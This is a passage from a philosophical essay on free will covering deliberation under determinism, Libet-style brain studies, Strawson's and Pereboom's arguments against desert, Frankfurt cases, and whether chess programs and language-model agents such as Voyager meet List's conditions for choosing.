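Chevarie-Cossette's own objection is about deciding, and it applies to "leeway sceptics", who believe that they never have a real alternative. It doesn't apply to all determinists, since a determinist may reasonably be a compatibilist. Skye, a leeway sceptic, is choosing between a run and a swim. She believes that she can't do one of them but doesn't know which. When she decides to run, running may, for all she believes, be the thing she can't do, and it is irrational to decide on something you think you quite probably can't do. Once she predicts that she will run, she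 can infer that she is able to, but by then she has already decided. Her uncertainty about whether she can do what she has decided to do lasts longer if she doubts her own resolve. Suppose she decides to visit her mother in two weeks but suspects that she won't go. Someone who isn't a leeway sceptic could still think that they *can* go, but Skye has to suspect that she can't.

As Chevarie-Cossette states, the argument fails if "can" has a conditional or dispositional meaning. On those meanings, Skye is wrong to think that she can't do one of the two, because she would swim if she chose to. So the argument doesn't work against someone who accepts the planning account and reads "can" as Yudkowsky does. It is a problem for someone who accepts the planning account but agrees with van Inwagen about what "can" means. That person might reply that she only needs to believe that deciding to run will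 make her run. But that comes close to accepting the conditional meaning she rejected.

### Predictions that reach the person they are about

If a machine that had never been wrong told the woman she would order coffee, she could still order tea to spite it. Her deliberation could therefore still matter, although a prediction could seem to make it pointless in a way that determinism by itself may not.

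Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, studies this with a box that has a red light and a green light. When someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other. Anyone could build this box from deterministic parts, so defying a prediction takes no special freedom. But if determinism is true, a predictor that knew enough should be able to predict which light the box will flash.

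Ismael's answer has two parts. First, determinism doesn't guarantee that anything inside the universe could know enough to predict what will happen. The future follows only from the *total* state of the world. However many facts a predictor gathers, the laws allow for something else that would change the result, and no list of local facts includes the fact that it is complete. In relativity, an event can affect what happens after a prediction even if it was too far away for a signal from it to reach the predictor in time.

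The second part matters more in a café. Once the machine announces its prediction, the announcement is one of the causes of what happens. To get the box right, the machine would have to take its own prediction into account, but doing so would change the prediction, and it would then have to take the new one into account. This problem doesn't arise if the machine doesn't announce its prediction.

People don't all respond as the box does. Here are three deterministic customers, and what each would order after hearing a prediction:

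| Customer | Hears "coffee" | Hears "tea" | Predictions that would come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary | Tea | Coffee | None |
| Prefers coffee and ignores predictions | Coffee | Coffee | "Coffee" |
| Suggestible | Coffee | Tea | Either |

Nobody can correctly tell the contrary customer what she will order, though an observer who knew how she worked could predict it and keep the prediction secret. The machine can correctly tell the second customer her order every day. She still orders coffee because she likes it better, and if her tastes changed, the prediction would have to change too.

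Ismael notes that some questions about the future work the opposite way. If we ask a machine, "What answer are you about to display?", whatever it displays will be correct, so the evidence doesn't restrict its answer. The same seems to be true when the woman concludes "I'll have tea". Her conclusion normally brings about the order, so she doesn't have to find out beforehand what she is going to do. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* argues that accounts based on this kind of freedom from evidence face significant problems, and that accounts based on ignorance, such as Kapitan's, are more promising. One problem is that people don't always do what they decide to do. For example, a smoker who resolves for the tenth time to stop tonight has plenty of evidence that he won't.

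### Caused or idle

All of these replies to van Inwagen assume that deliberating changes what people do. Determinism implies that earlier events *cause* deliberation. It doesn't imply that deliberation is *idle*, or bypassed, which would mean that the person would have done the same thing however the deliberation had gone. If the woman would have got a different drink by weighing her options differently, something depends on how she weighs them. This is an objection to the gloomy picture that Evans (2024) describes in *Architects of Our Own Experience*, on which there is only ever one available outcome, so that "there is nothing at stake" when we weigh our options.

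The commuter's program is caused, but its calculation still matters because different figures can change its answer. Suppose instead that her phone displayed the three scores every morning while a separate rule always booked the bus, so that changing the scores never changed the booking. If brain scientists found that people are built like this phone, the woman's belief that she will do what she judges best would be false, and the planning account would describe a process that has no effect on what she does.

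*Neurocognitive free will* (Hills, 2019) reports that many people have called free will an illusion because unconscious brain activity sometimes comes before conscious activity. The best-known evidence comes from *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity* (Benjamin Libet and colleagues, 1983). Participants flexed a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it while watching a spot go round a clock face every 2.56 seconds. Afterwards they said where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that is visible when many movements are averaged. When people hadn't planned the movement in advance, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle moved, but they reported the urge only about 200 milliseconds before. This suggested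 to many readers that the brain had decided a third of a second before the person knew.

Soon, Brass, Heinze and Haynes found a much longer lead in *Unconscious Determinants of Free Decisions in the Human Brain* (2008). Participants pressed a left or right button whenever they liked while a scanner measured blood oxygen in their brains. They watched a changing series of letters and reported which one was showing when they decided. A computer program could predict which button they would press from activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, up to seven seconds before the reported decision. Because blood flow lags behind neural activity, the researchers estimated that the neural activity came up to ten seconds before the decision.

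The predictions were only about 60% accurate, when guessing would give 50%. A program would do equally well if it was given the correct answer one time in five and guessed the other four times. Scanners miss a great deal, so the brain may contain more information about the choice than this accuracy suggests. But a weak early bias would explain the result just as well as an early decision, since people with no reason to prefer left or right may well follow any slight leaning.

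Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene questioned whether the readiness potential shows a decision at all. In *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement* (2012), they model the build-up as a quantity *x* that changes a little at each small time step Δt:

change in *x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δt + *c*ξ√Δt

Here *I* is a weak, constant push from the instruction to move at some point, *kx* is a leak that pulls *x* back down, and the last term is random noise, with ξ drawn afresh at each step. The person moves when *x* crosses a threshold. If we line up many such movements and average *x* over the period before them, we get a smooth rise that starts long before the crossing, because *x* had to be high just before each crossing. On this model, the brain commits to moving only at the crossing, much nearer to when Libet's participants reported the urge.

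The researchers tested this by interrupting people with clicks at random times and asking them to move at once. If *x* drifts up and down all the time, the fastest responses should come when it already happens to be close to the threshold. They found a slow drift like the readiness potential before those responses, although nobody could have been preparing for a click they didn't expect. This supports the model, but other models might predict the same drift.

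None of these participants had anything to deliberate about. In *Neural Precursors of Decisions That Matter* (2019), Maoz, Yaffe, Koch and Mudrik compared choices that mattered with choices that didn't. People pressed a left or right button to choose between two charities. In some rounds, the choice could send $1,000 to the charity they picked. In others, both charities would get $500 whichever button they pressed. The usual readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was largely absent before the ones that mattered. So we can't assume that Libet's result carries over to decisions people make for reasons. But scalp electrodes may have missed other early activity, and deliberate choices surely have some causes in the brain.

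Later work made the original finding look less secure. Braun, Wessler and Friese combined the evidence in *A Meta-Analysis of Libet-Style Experiments* (2021) and found the same overall order of events as Libet. But only six studies had measured the crucial interval between the brain activity and the conscious intention, and their estimate of it was very uncertain. In the same year, Schurger, Hu, Pak and Roskies argued in *What Is the Readiness Potential?* that the modelling work is a reason to reassess what the signal shows about free will.

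Deliberation could still affect a choice that was perfectly predicted from an early recording, because the recording might have captured the deliberation itself. Hills describes experiments on hippocampal place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location. Before an animal chooses where to go, these cells often replay patterns from its past experiences, as if the animal were trying out its options. An experimenter who predicted the choice from this replay would have recorded part of the process by which the animal chose.

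A better test is to interfere with people's thinking and see whether their behaviour changes. Hills reports that people who try to produce a random series of numbers become more predictable when they work under time pressure or do a demanding memory task at the same time, so effortful thought evidently affects the numbers they produce. But making up random numbers is very different from choosing between reasons. To show that deliberation makes no difference, researchers would have to change how people weigh their reasons and find that they still made the same choices.

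It is harder to rule out the narrower possibility that a lower price for tea might change the woman's order through a comparison she never becomes aware of, while her conscious reasoning only describes the result. This would upset anyone who identifies herself with her conscious thoughts. But the planning account doesn't require the comparison to be conscious, and if the price changes her order by changing that comparison, her deliberation still affects what she orders.

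## Looking for what is left over: ultimate origin, unpredictability and blame

The last way to check a dissolution is to see whether anyone can still state a question. The woman in the café can, even if she accepts the whole planning account of how she chose. She didn't choose the tastes that led her to coffee, so she may wonder whether the choice was really hers. She may also wonder whether freedom needs a future that is physically open, rather than just one she can't foresee. And if she leaves without paying, she may ask whether she deserves blame.

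### Having to make yourself first

Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argued that nobody is truly responsible for anything, whether or not determinism is true. He explains "truly" with the story of heaven and hell. True responsibility is the kind that would make it at least intelligible that eternal torment could be a just punishment for some people, and eternal bliss a just reward for others. Atheists can understand the idea too, and he thinks many believe in this kind of responsibility. His argument runs like this:

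1. The actions that matter here are those a person does for a reason.
2. What she does for a reason depends on how she is mentally.
3. So to be truly responsible for what she does, she must be truly responsible for how she is mentally, at least in some respects.
4. For that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in bringing it about.
5. She can't make such a choice without already having some principles of choice, P1, such as values and preferences.
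6. She is then truly responsible for the result only if she is truly responsible for having P1.
7. For that, she must have chosen P1 as well.
8. She could have done so only in the light of still earlier principles, P2.
9. The same goes for P2, and so on. She would have to complete an infinite series of choices, which is impossible.
10. So nobody is truly responsible for what they do.

Strawson allows that people can change themselves. A man may train himself out of a bad temper, but to do so he needs a wish to change and enough persistence to succeed. If he owes those to heredity and upbringing, he was lucky to have them. If he owes them to an earlier effort, we can ask where that effort came from. Chance doesn't make him responsible either, because he is no more responsible for a random event in his brain than for his genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral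 Responsibility* (2018) quotes another sceptic, Neil Levy, who writes that "we cannot undo the effects of luck with more luck".

Strawson reports that in fifteen years only two of his students rejected the argument. Philosophers have been harder to persuade. The step to dispute is step 3, which relies on the principle that a person is responsible for an action only if she is responsible for whatever in her produced it. Randolph Clarke and Alfred Mele have both challenged this principle. A defender of Strawson replies that holding someone responsible is highly counterintuitive when nothing that contributed to her action was up to her.

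The principle looks false as a claim about control, because the commuter's program controls how she gets to work even though somebody else wrote it. It is much more plausible as a claim about who could deserve hell, and Strawson did define true responsibility in those terms. So he may well be right about eternal punishment without having shown that the woman's order wasn't up to her.

In *The Ultimate Source*, part of his 2008 solution to the homework problem, Yudkowsky argues that a person's decision is still her own when her upbringing helped cause it. He returns to the person who runs into a burning orphanage, and supposes that she wouldn't have done it if her parents hadn't taught her to help others. Her upbringing and her decision both caused the rescue, he says, because events have long causal histories, not single true causes. For example, an asteroid could have prevented the assassination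 of John F. Kennedy by landing on Lee Harvey Oswald.

He adds that her present state "screens off" her past. If her parents had raised her differently, but exactly the same brain had somehow ended up in front of the fire, she would have done the same thing. In terms of probability, let B be the complete state of her brain and surroundings at the fire, and U her upbringing:

P(rescue | B, U) = P(rescue | B)

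Screening off isn't enough by itself to settle who is responsible. The state of a bullet in flight screens off the gunman in the same way, yet we still blame the gunman. Yudkowsky's better point is that the deciding happened in the rescuer. Superhero comics she read as a child may have made her braver, but she, not their writers, pictured this fire and agonised over its risks.

He also explains why people want to be more than one cause among many. The rescuer notices that she would have left the orphanage if she had needed to run next door to prevent a nuclear war, so her empathy didn't force her to go in. She finds the same about every other motive she examines, and concludes that something beyond all of them must have made the decision. The commuter's program shows why this conclusion is wrong. Cost favours the bicycle and arrival time favours the taxi. Neither figure settles the answer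 alone, but all the figures together do, and the program has no extra part that picks between them.

To be the *sole* source of your decisions, you would need to control your nature and your entire past as a novelist controls a character's. You would also need to have written your own life without it having influenced you first. Yudkowsky calls this Author* control, and he doesn't see how even a time machine could provide it. A woman who went back in time and built herself out of atoms would still be guided by the nature she already had.

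Strawson and Yudkowsky agree that nobody can create herself, but disagree about whether people feel as if they had. Strawson imagines someone about to spend her last ten-pound note on a cake when she meets someone collecting for Oxfam on the shop's steps. He says it will seem to her that she is radically free, and ultimately responsible for what she does next, even if she accepts his argument. Yudkowsky thinks we should find out when the feeling occurs before deciding what it means. On his account, it occurs when a person believes she can carry out each of several actions without interference, doesn't yet know which she will take, and is still judging their consequences.

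His account is probably too narrow, since an option can seem open to someone who is sure she won't take it. But it doesn't involve having made oneself, and the studies of choosing give no sign that people feel they have done so, although participants weren't asked. We should therefore reject self-creation as a condition on choosing. No discovery about brains or physics could satisfy that demand, and we can explain why people make it. This doesn't refute Strawson's claim about punishment, which is only about what a person would need in order to *deserve* something.

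### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom, the sceptic who defended determinists' right to deliberate, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a regress. Caruso (2014) summarises his argument, which uses four stories in which Professor Plum kills White for personal gain. In each story, something beyond Plum's control causes him to reason selfishly, and that reasoning makes his decision inevitable.

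| Case | What makes Plum reason selfishly |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he starts to think |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life |
| 3 | His community trained him strictly when he was too young to resist |
| 4 | Ordinary causes in a deterministic world |

Pereboom has Plum meet every condition compatibilists usually set. Plum is often selfish, so the decision isn't out of character. He has no irresistible desire to kill and doesn't wish his desires were different. He would have spared White if his reasons had been different in certain ways, so he passes the test of varying his reasons, and his deliberation isn't idle.

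Pereboom finds it intuitive that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He means responsibility in the sense of *basic desert*, in which a person deserves blame just because she knowingly did wrong, whether or not blaming her would do any good. He then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that could make Plum responsible in one and not in the other. If so, Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either, and any of us could be in the situation that Case 4 describes.

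Compatibilists who take a "soft line" look for a difference between the cases. In a recent example, *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff argues that direct manipulation interferes with the causal process so badly that Plum isn't exercising intentional agency. This is plausible for the button, which changes how Plum reasons that same day. But the neuroscientists in Case 2 did their work decades earlier, and Plum has reasoned for himself ever since. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Pereboom's side can write a new story that includes whatever condition a soft-liner says is missing. Some newer versions leave out the manipulators.

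The "hard line" is to say that Plum is responsible in all four cases. Many people find that hard to believe of Case 2, but someone who is confident that ordinary murderers deserve blame can start from Case 4 and work backwards. In the surveys, people's judgments of responsibility changed with how vivid a story was, so neither starting point looks very firm.

### Would an open future help?

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson considers whether freedom might need a special kind of unpredictability. He points out that ordinary randomness is predictable in one respect, because we can know the odds. Knightian freedom, as he calls it, would be physical unpredictability that nobody could put odds on, even in principle. The term recalls the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainty that can't be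 given odds.

Aaronson looks for it in the initial conditions of the universe, without changing its laws. His "freebits" are quantum states that survive from the early universe and that no one could assign probabilities to. A brain might amplify them until they affected a decision. Quantum theory forbids anyone to copy an unknown state perfectly, so a predictor couldn't simply copy the person's freebits. In the comments on his blog, Aaronson says it would be amusing if tiny variations in the radiation left over from the Big Bang affected what you eat for breakfast. A reader objected that this radiation comes from a hot plasma that physicists understand well, and that the plasma would block signals from anything earlier. Aaronson replied that he had worried about this a great deal and didn't know the answer. He describes himself as sceptical of the whole picture.

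He was also willing to grant this unpredictability to a gerbil, so it can't be enough for moral responsibility. Another commenter invented a "freebit vampire", which drains people of their freebits and leaves them predictable. If it attacked the woman in the café, she would still compare the drinks according to her tastes, and both would still seem open to her. She might reasonably mind losing her protection against a perfect predictor, but she doesn't need that protection to make choices.

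The neurogeneticist Kevin Mitchell makes a more ambitious case in his book *Free Agents* (2023). He argues that physics at the smallest scale doesn't fix what an organism will do, and that evolution has produced creatures that take advantage of this. Random activity in the brain helps to generate possible actions, and the organism selects among them according to its own goals. Potter (2025) develops a related view in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, a doctoral thesis that Mitchell supervised. Potter argues that modern physics doesn't support the idea that the past has fixed our choices. He also offers a model of deliberation in which several actions are physically open to a person and she has enough control to choose between them.

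Physicists haven't settled whether the universe is deterministic, since quantum mechanics has both deterministic and indeterministic interpretations. Van Inwagen, although a libertarian himself, described the difficulty that follows if Potter is right. In his thought experiment, God rewinds the world a thousand times to just before the woman speaks, and she orders coffee in 700 of the replays and tea in 300. Everything about her up to that moment is the same each time, so nothing about her explains why she orders coffee in one replay and tea in another. Pereboom raises the same objection about a person whose moral and selfish motives are evenly balanced. If earlier events only make her decision 50% probable, and nothing else has any influence, then nothing, including the person herself, settles what she does.

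Some libertarians reply that the agent herself settles what she does, as a cause over and above the events in her brain. Pereboom grants that this would give her control, but thinks it fits badly with physics. Suppose the laws give a certain kind of bodily movement a probability of 0.32. In 10,000 cases, the movement should occur about 3,200 times, and the count should almost always fall between 3,050 and 3,350. If independent agents were freely deciding each case, it would be a wild coincidence for their decisions to keep matching that probability.

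Mitchell and Potter avoid this problem because their agent is the living organism, not something added to it. Their account depends on where chance enters. If chance affects only which options occur to the woman, such as hot chocolate, her control comes from comparing them afterwards. A deterministic process that shuffled her ideas thoroughly enough would serve her just as well. If chance enters the comparison itself, the replays are a problem again. Potter answers five versions of this objection about luck and concludes that an open choice need not be lucky. That is plausible for most choices, since someone who would order coffee in 99 replays out of 100 clearly has some control over her order. This shows that chance can leave control intact, but not that chance adds to it.

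So the planning account answers the question about openness, as far as choosing is concerned. The woman's options would seem open to her, and comparing them would be worthwhile, whether or not the universe is deterministic. If it isn't, she could also have ordered tea with everything beforehand exactly the same, but that wouldn't make the order any more hers. Some people want that possibility, and we can find out only through physics whether they have it.

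### Blame without alternatives

Much of the debate about free will relies on the principle that people are morally responsible only for actions they could have avoided. Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that this principle is false.

In Frankfurt's example, Black wants Jones to do something, say rob a shop, but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. Black is excellent at telling what Jones will decide, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before one decision and never before the other. If Black sees that Jones is going to leave the shop alone, he will make sure that Jones decides to rob it and does so. He might use a terrible threat, a potion, hypnosis, or direct interference with Jones's brain. Frankfurt lets readers pick whatever method would convince them that Jones had no alternative. Jones decides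 to rob the shop for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes.

Jones couldn't have avoided the robbery, but he seems just as much to blame as if Black had been absent. Frankfurt argues that this is because the lack of an alternative played no part in leading Jones to act.

One reply is that Jones did have an alternative, since he could have twitched. Uzquiano calls this the "flicker of freedom" response in *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*. But it is hard to see why Jones's guilt should depend on such a slight alternative. A second reply, from Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet, is stronger. If the missing twitch guarantees that Jones will decide on robbery, the story assumes determinism, and an incompatibilist won't agree that he is responsible. If it doesn't guarantee this, Jones might still decide against robbery.

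Pereboom designed a case to avoid both problems. Joe is considering an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only if he first paid a certain amount of attention to his moral reasons. He can do that at will, but even then he might still cheat. A hidden device would detect the attention and make him cheat. Joe never pays that much attention and cheats on his own. Nothing determines that he will, because until he decides, he could still start attending to his reasons. His only way to avoid blame would be to trigger a device he has never heard of, and Pereboom denies that being able to escape blame by accident could explain why he is blameworthy.

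Frankfurt's case matters to the planning account because Jones fails the test of varying his reasons. With Black on watch, no reason would have kept him from robbing the shop. If leaving the shop alone seemed reachable to him, he was mistaken, much as the commuter's program is mistaken about taxis during a strike. We blame him anyway, because of the comparison he actually made. The right meaning of "could have" may therefore matter more when we deliberate than when we blame. This doesn't answer Pereboom's objection to compatibilism. He accepts that blame doesn't require alternatives, but says it depends on the *source* of the action, which is the subject of the Plum cases.

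### Resentment and punishment

Galen Strawson's father, P. F. Strawson, thought both sides had started in the wrong place. In his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", he asks what we are doing when we hold people responsible. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but only the contempt makes me resent him. Similarly, I feel grateful when someone meant to help me, but not when I merely happened to benefit. Resentment and gratitude are responses to the good or ill will people show us.

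We set resentment aside when someone showed no ill will, as when he stepped on my hand because he was pushed or didn't know it was there. We also set it aside when we can't deal with someone in the ordinary way, because he is a small child or severely deranged. With such a person we take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and think about how to manage or treat him. Determinism doesn't imply that every action is an accident or that everyone is deranged, so it gives us no reason to extend these excuses to everybody. Strawson doubted that we could give up resentment altogether. If we could, he thought, we would have to decide whether to do so by asking whether it would make human life better or worse.

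The planning account fits this well. If the woman leaves without paying, and the owner's loss counted for nothing when she compared her options, the owner's resentment responds to a real feature of how she decided. This is true even though earlier causes explain why the loss counted for nothing. P. F. Strawson's son Galen objects that a reaction can be natural, and even indispensable in practice, without being fair. According to the regress argument, punishing people for what they do is no more just than punishing them for the colour of their hair.

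Pereboom would keep more of ordinary life than that comparison suggests. The owner can still ask the woman why she did it, demand an apology and expect her to change, in order to protect himself, repair relations with her and help her become more honest. Pereboom would give up resentment that assumes she deserves to suffer, and any punishment whose only purpose is to give her what she deserves. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky draws a similar conclusion in *Determined* (2023) from the biological and social causes behind every act. He compares a dangerous person to a car with faulty brakes, which we should keep off the road without thinking that it deserves to be kept off. But Sapolsky also needs a moral premise like Strawson's third step, because even a complete list of causes doesn't by itself imply that nobody deserves anything.

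Other purposes of punishment don't depend on desert. Deterrence works through deliberation. If the commuter's program had to subtract an expected fine of 5 units for cycling, the bicycle's score would fall from 14 to 9 and the program would return the taxi, which scores 10, though nobody thinks the program deserved the fine. A familiar problem with deterrence is that punishing an innocent person might deter people just as well if they believed he was guilty. Pereboom appeals instead to people's right to protect themselves from harm. That right gives no reason to punish harmless people, but it might allow a government to detain someone dangerous who hasn't yet done anything wrong, and sceptics have to explain what would prevent this.

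Gregg Caruso and Stephen Morris suggest a way to isolate the kind of desert that sceptics deny. They imagine an all-knowing judge who deals with people after their deaths, when punishment can no longer protect, reform or deter anyone. Someone who thinks the judge should still treat a murderer even slightly worse than other people believes in basic desert. Two people could agree about determinism, and about every step by which the murderer's brain compared his options, and still disagree about what the judge should do, without either of them misunderstanding how choosing works. They would have to settle this disagreement about justice by moral argument.

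## Applying the account to an AI system

Yudkowsky had machines in mind when he wrote his account of "could". He explains in *Possibility and Could-ness* that he wanted to write about building a friendly AI and expected someone to object: "But it's a machine; it can't make choices". The objector's reason is that the machine couldn't have done anything except what it did. This seems true of the commuter's program, which would return "bicycle" every time unless someone changed the figures.

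### The parity argument

If determinism is true, the commuter's own decisions are as fixed as her program's. That suggests this reply to the critic:

1. If determinism prevents a program from choosing, it prevents a person from choosing too.
2. Determinism doesn't prevent a person from choosing.
3. So it doesn't prevent a program from choosing.

The second premise is compatibilist, and van Inwagen would reject it. He could accept the first premise and still conclude that in a deterministic world neither the commuter nor her program can do otherwise. So the argument shows only that, in such a world, either both people and programs can do otherwise or neither can.

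Someone might reject the first premise because brains may not be deterministic, whereas ordinary programs are. But a programmer could connect the commuter's program to a device that measures radioactive decay and have it pick at random on one morning in ten. The program would then have several physically possible outputs, and hardly anyone would think this made it able to choose. A critic who replies that people have the right *kind* of indeterminism, or a soul, needs a further argument, since the objection can no longer be that the machine is able to do only one thing.

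The same reasoning applies to reductionism. List quotes Dennett's remark that a person is an assemblage of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. If a system made of parts that don't choose can't itself choose, then people can't choose either.

In Yudkowsky's sense of "could", the critic can also be right about the physics but wrong about the choice. A man could jump off a cliff even if his mind makes it impossible that he will. Likewise, the commuter's program could return "taxi" even though today's figures make it impossible that it will.

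The parity argument removes one reason for saying that machines can't choose, but it doesn't show that any particular program does. A pocket calculator is deterministic too, and so is a program that prints "bicycle" every morning without checking the fares. We still need a way to tell which machines choose.

### List's three conditions

List proposes to judge machines by the same conditions he applies to people:

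- **Intentional agency:** the system acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. A belief here is a representation of how things are, and a desire is a representation of how things should be, or a ranking of outcomes.
- **Alternative possibilities:** there are different courses of action it could take, in the sense he calls agential possibility.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

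List uses Dennett's intentional stance to find out whether a system meets these conditions. Taking this stance means explaining the system by attributing beliefs and goals to it. Dennett sometimes wrote as if any system we can usefully predict this way is an agent by definition. List worries that this makes agency depend on the observer. He treats a successful explanation as *evidence* of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes her able to.

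He derives the alternatives from the form of such explanations. When political scientists explain a vote, they assume that the voter had several parties to choose from, compared them somehow, and picked one. People also tend to ask contrastive questions, such as why a self-driving car kept going at a junction instead of stopping. Anyone who answers by citing the car's goals has to treat stopping as one of its options.

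The condition on control has an exact definition. A mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if two counterfactuals are true:

1. If the person did not have that mental state, she would not perform the action.
2. If she had that mental state in other similar circumstances, she would also perform the action.

List's example is raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. He wouldn't have raised it without the intention to vote "yes", and he would have raised it with that intention even if other details of the meeting had been slightly different. But if a few of his neurons had fired differently, he would probably still have intended to vote "yes" and raised his arm, so raising it didn't depend on that exact neural state.

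The same result holds for the commuter's program. Suppose it returns "taxi" because the taxi has the highest score. If the taxi hadn't scored highest, the program wouldn't have returned "taxi", and if the taxi scored highest on another morning, the program would return "taxi" again. The exact pattern of voltages in her phone doesn't make this kind of difference, because many other patterns would also have given the taxi the highest score.

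### Why a chess program is a hard case

A thermostat can also meet the condition on control. We can say that it turns on the heating because it "believes" the room is colder than it "wants". It wouldn't have turned on the heating if it hadn't registered the room as too cold, but it still would have if it had registered this because of an open window instead of a frosty night.

List excludes the thermostat for a different reason. He thinks we should credit a system with free will only if treating it as a choice-making agent explains its behavior clearly better than the alternatives. A metal strip that bends as it cools and closes a switch explains everything the thermostat does, so attributing beliefs and desires to it adds nothing to the explanation.

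List says the same about a chess program that seems to choose, because it considers every legal move and plays the one its objective function rates highest. He argues that we could equally describe the program as a system whose states are board positions, with a fixed rule that takes each position to the next. That description mentions no options or goals, and he thinks it explains the program's behaviour just as well.

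This verdict is awkward for anyone who accepts the planning account, since a chess program that uses search compares moves much as the commuter's program compares ways to get to work. McCarthy credited such programs with choices. List's redescription also fits a program that looks up its moves in a table. Both programs map positions to positions by a fixed rule, so the redescription omits that only one of them compares moves.

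The rule is also hard to state without comparing moves. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, so nobody could write out the move for each one or learn anything from the result. The short version, "play the move with the highest rating", relies on comparing moves. List partly concedes this in a footnote, where he writes that if we need the objective function to define the rule, one might argue that we haven't really got rid of the language of choice.

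He could reply that the program's code is a short mechanical explanation that doesn't mention beliefs. But the code contains a loop that goes through the legal moves and rates each one, so the mechanism itself compares the options, whether we call the ratings "desires" or just numbers.

The mechanical explanation is probably not the better one for a strong program, either. If a chess program gives up a rook, we learn much more from a commentator who says it is trying to trap the king than from a printout of its calculations. Dennett used a chess computer as a standard example of the intentional stance. Many of the strongest programs now rate positions with trained neural networks, which are hard to explain in any other way.

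So there are really two tests here, and they can give different answers:

| System | Does it compare options before acting? | Do beliefs and goals explain it clearly better than its mechanism does? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No |
| Chess program that uses a table | No | No |
| Commuter's program | Yes | No, since the whole calculation fits on a page |
| Chess program that searches | Yes | No, according to List, but arguably yes for a strong one |

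List's verdict is consistent if it means only that we lack good evidence of free will in a simple chess program. That lack of evidence doesn't show that the program makes no choices, because List treats the need to explain a system as an agent as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. He also allows that free will comes in degrees and that agency can be rich or narrow, so it would fit his view better to say that a chess program makes choices of a very narrow kind, with goals and options limited to the board.

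McCarthy argues that behaviour alone can't show whether a system makes choices. *Interrogating artificial agency* similarly concludes that judging whether a system is an agent requires examining both its architecture and its behaviour.

### Agents built on language models

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Programmers turn it into an agent by letting it run programs and use other tools, see the results, and repeat until it finishes a task.

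List doesn't claim that any existing AI agent has free will, but he answers several objections to the idea. One is that a language model has no stable beliefs, because it merely produces text that statistically fits its input and may give different users opposite answers. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that accurate beliefs might help a system predict text, as they help a person get from Prague to Toronto. Whether a model has such beliefs is then largely an empirical question. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found units in language models that reliably encode where places are and when events happened.

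The philosopher Sven Nyholm has raised a different objection, that these machines act only when people start and supervise them. List replies that an agent can be dormant between tasks, like a hibernating animal, and still make choices while it is active. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for months and responds to threats that nobody listed in advance.

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, went further in 2025. He applied List's conditions to two agents and found that both seem to meet all three, according to the university's announcement, *AI meets the conditions for having free will*. One was Voyager, which uses a language model to play Minecraft. It sets itself tasks, writes short programs to carry them out, and saves the programs that work. The other was Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone. The Debrief's *Does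 ‘Minecraft’ Have Free Will?* quotes his claim that the "best (and only viable)" way to explain their behaviour is to suppose they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. Martela thinks the conclusion applies broadly to current agents that use language models.

Voyager is a reasonable example. It went looking for iron rather than more wood because it wanted a better pickaxe. We can also describe it as a loop in which one request to the model proposes a task and another asks for code, but that description doesn't explain the choice. Spitenik is much weaker evidence because it is an imaginary drone that behaves however its inventor says it does. It can illustrate the conditions but can't show that a real machine meets them.

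Martela calls what these agents have "functional free will". He told ZME Science that something has free will if, observing it from the outside, we must assume that it makes free choices in order to understand it. This makes free will depend on what we are able to understand. If researchers worked out how the numbers inside a language model produce its behaviour, we would no longer *have* to assume that it chooses, and on this definition it would lose its free will without changing. People would lose theirs too if neuroscience could fully explain their behaviour. List avoids this result because he treats an explanation in terms of choices only as evidence of free will. He also dislikes Martela's contrast between "functional" and "physical" free will, since it may suggest that machines have a lesser version. In his view, free will is not a physical property even in people.

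Other philosophers doubt that language models are agents at all. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, argues for using "agent" more narrowly, to mean something that things can be "up to". The woman in the café wanted to know something similar about herself. Neither Martela's definition nor a list of things that Voyager does will settle whether anything is up to an AI system. Knowing what happens inside the system before it acts would help.

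### What happens inside the model

A language model produces one token at a time, so it may seem never to consider anything further ahead. If that were true, its options at each step would be only the possible next tokens, and its "choice" would be a random draw weighted by probability.

In 2025, a team led by Jack Lindsey at the AI company Anthropic tested this assumption on one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and described the experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The researchers found that representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line, so it had not waited until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. It then wrote a line about a starving rabbit.

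To test whether these representations affected the result, the researchers altered them. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they put in a representation of "green", it wrote a line whose earlier words led up to "green" and made sense of it, rather than just attaching it to the old line.

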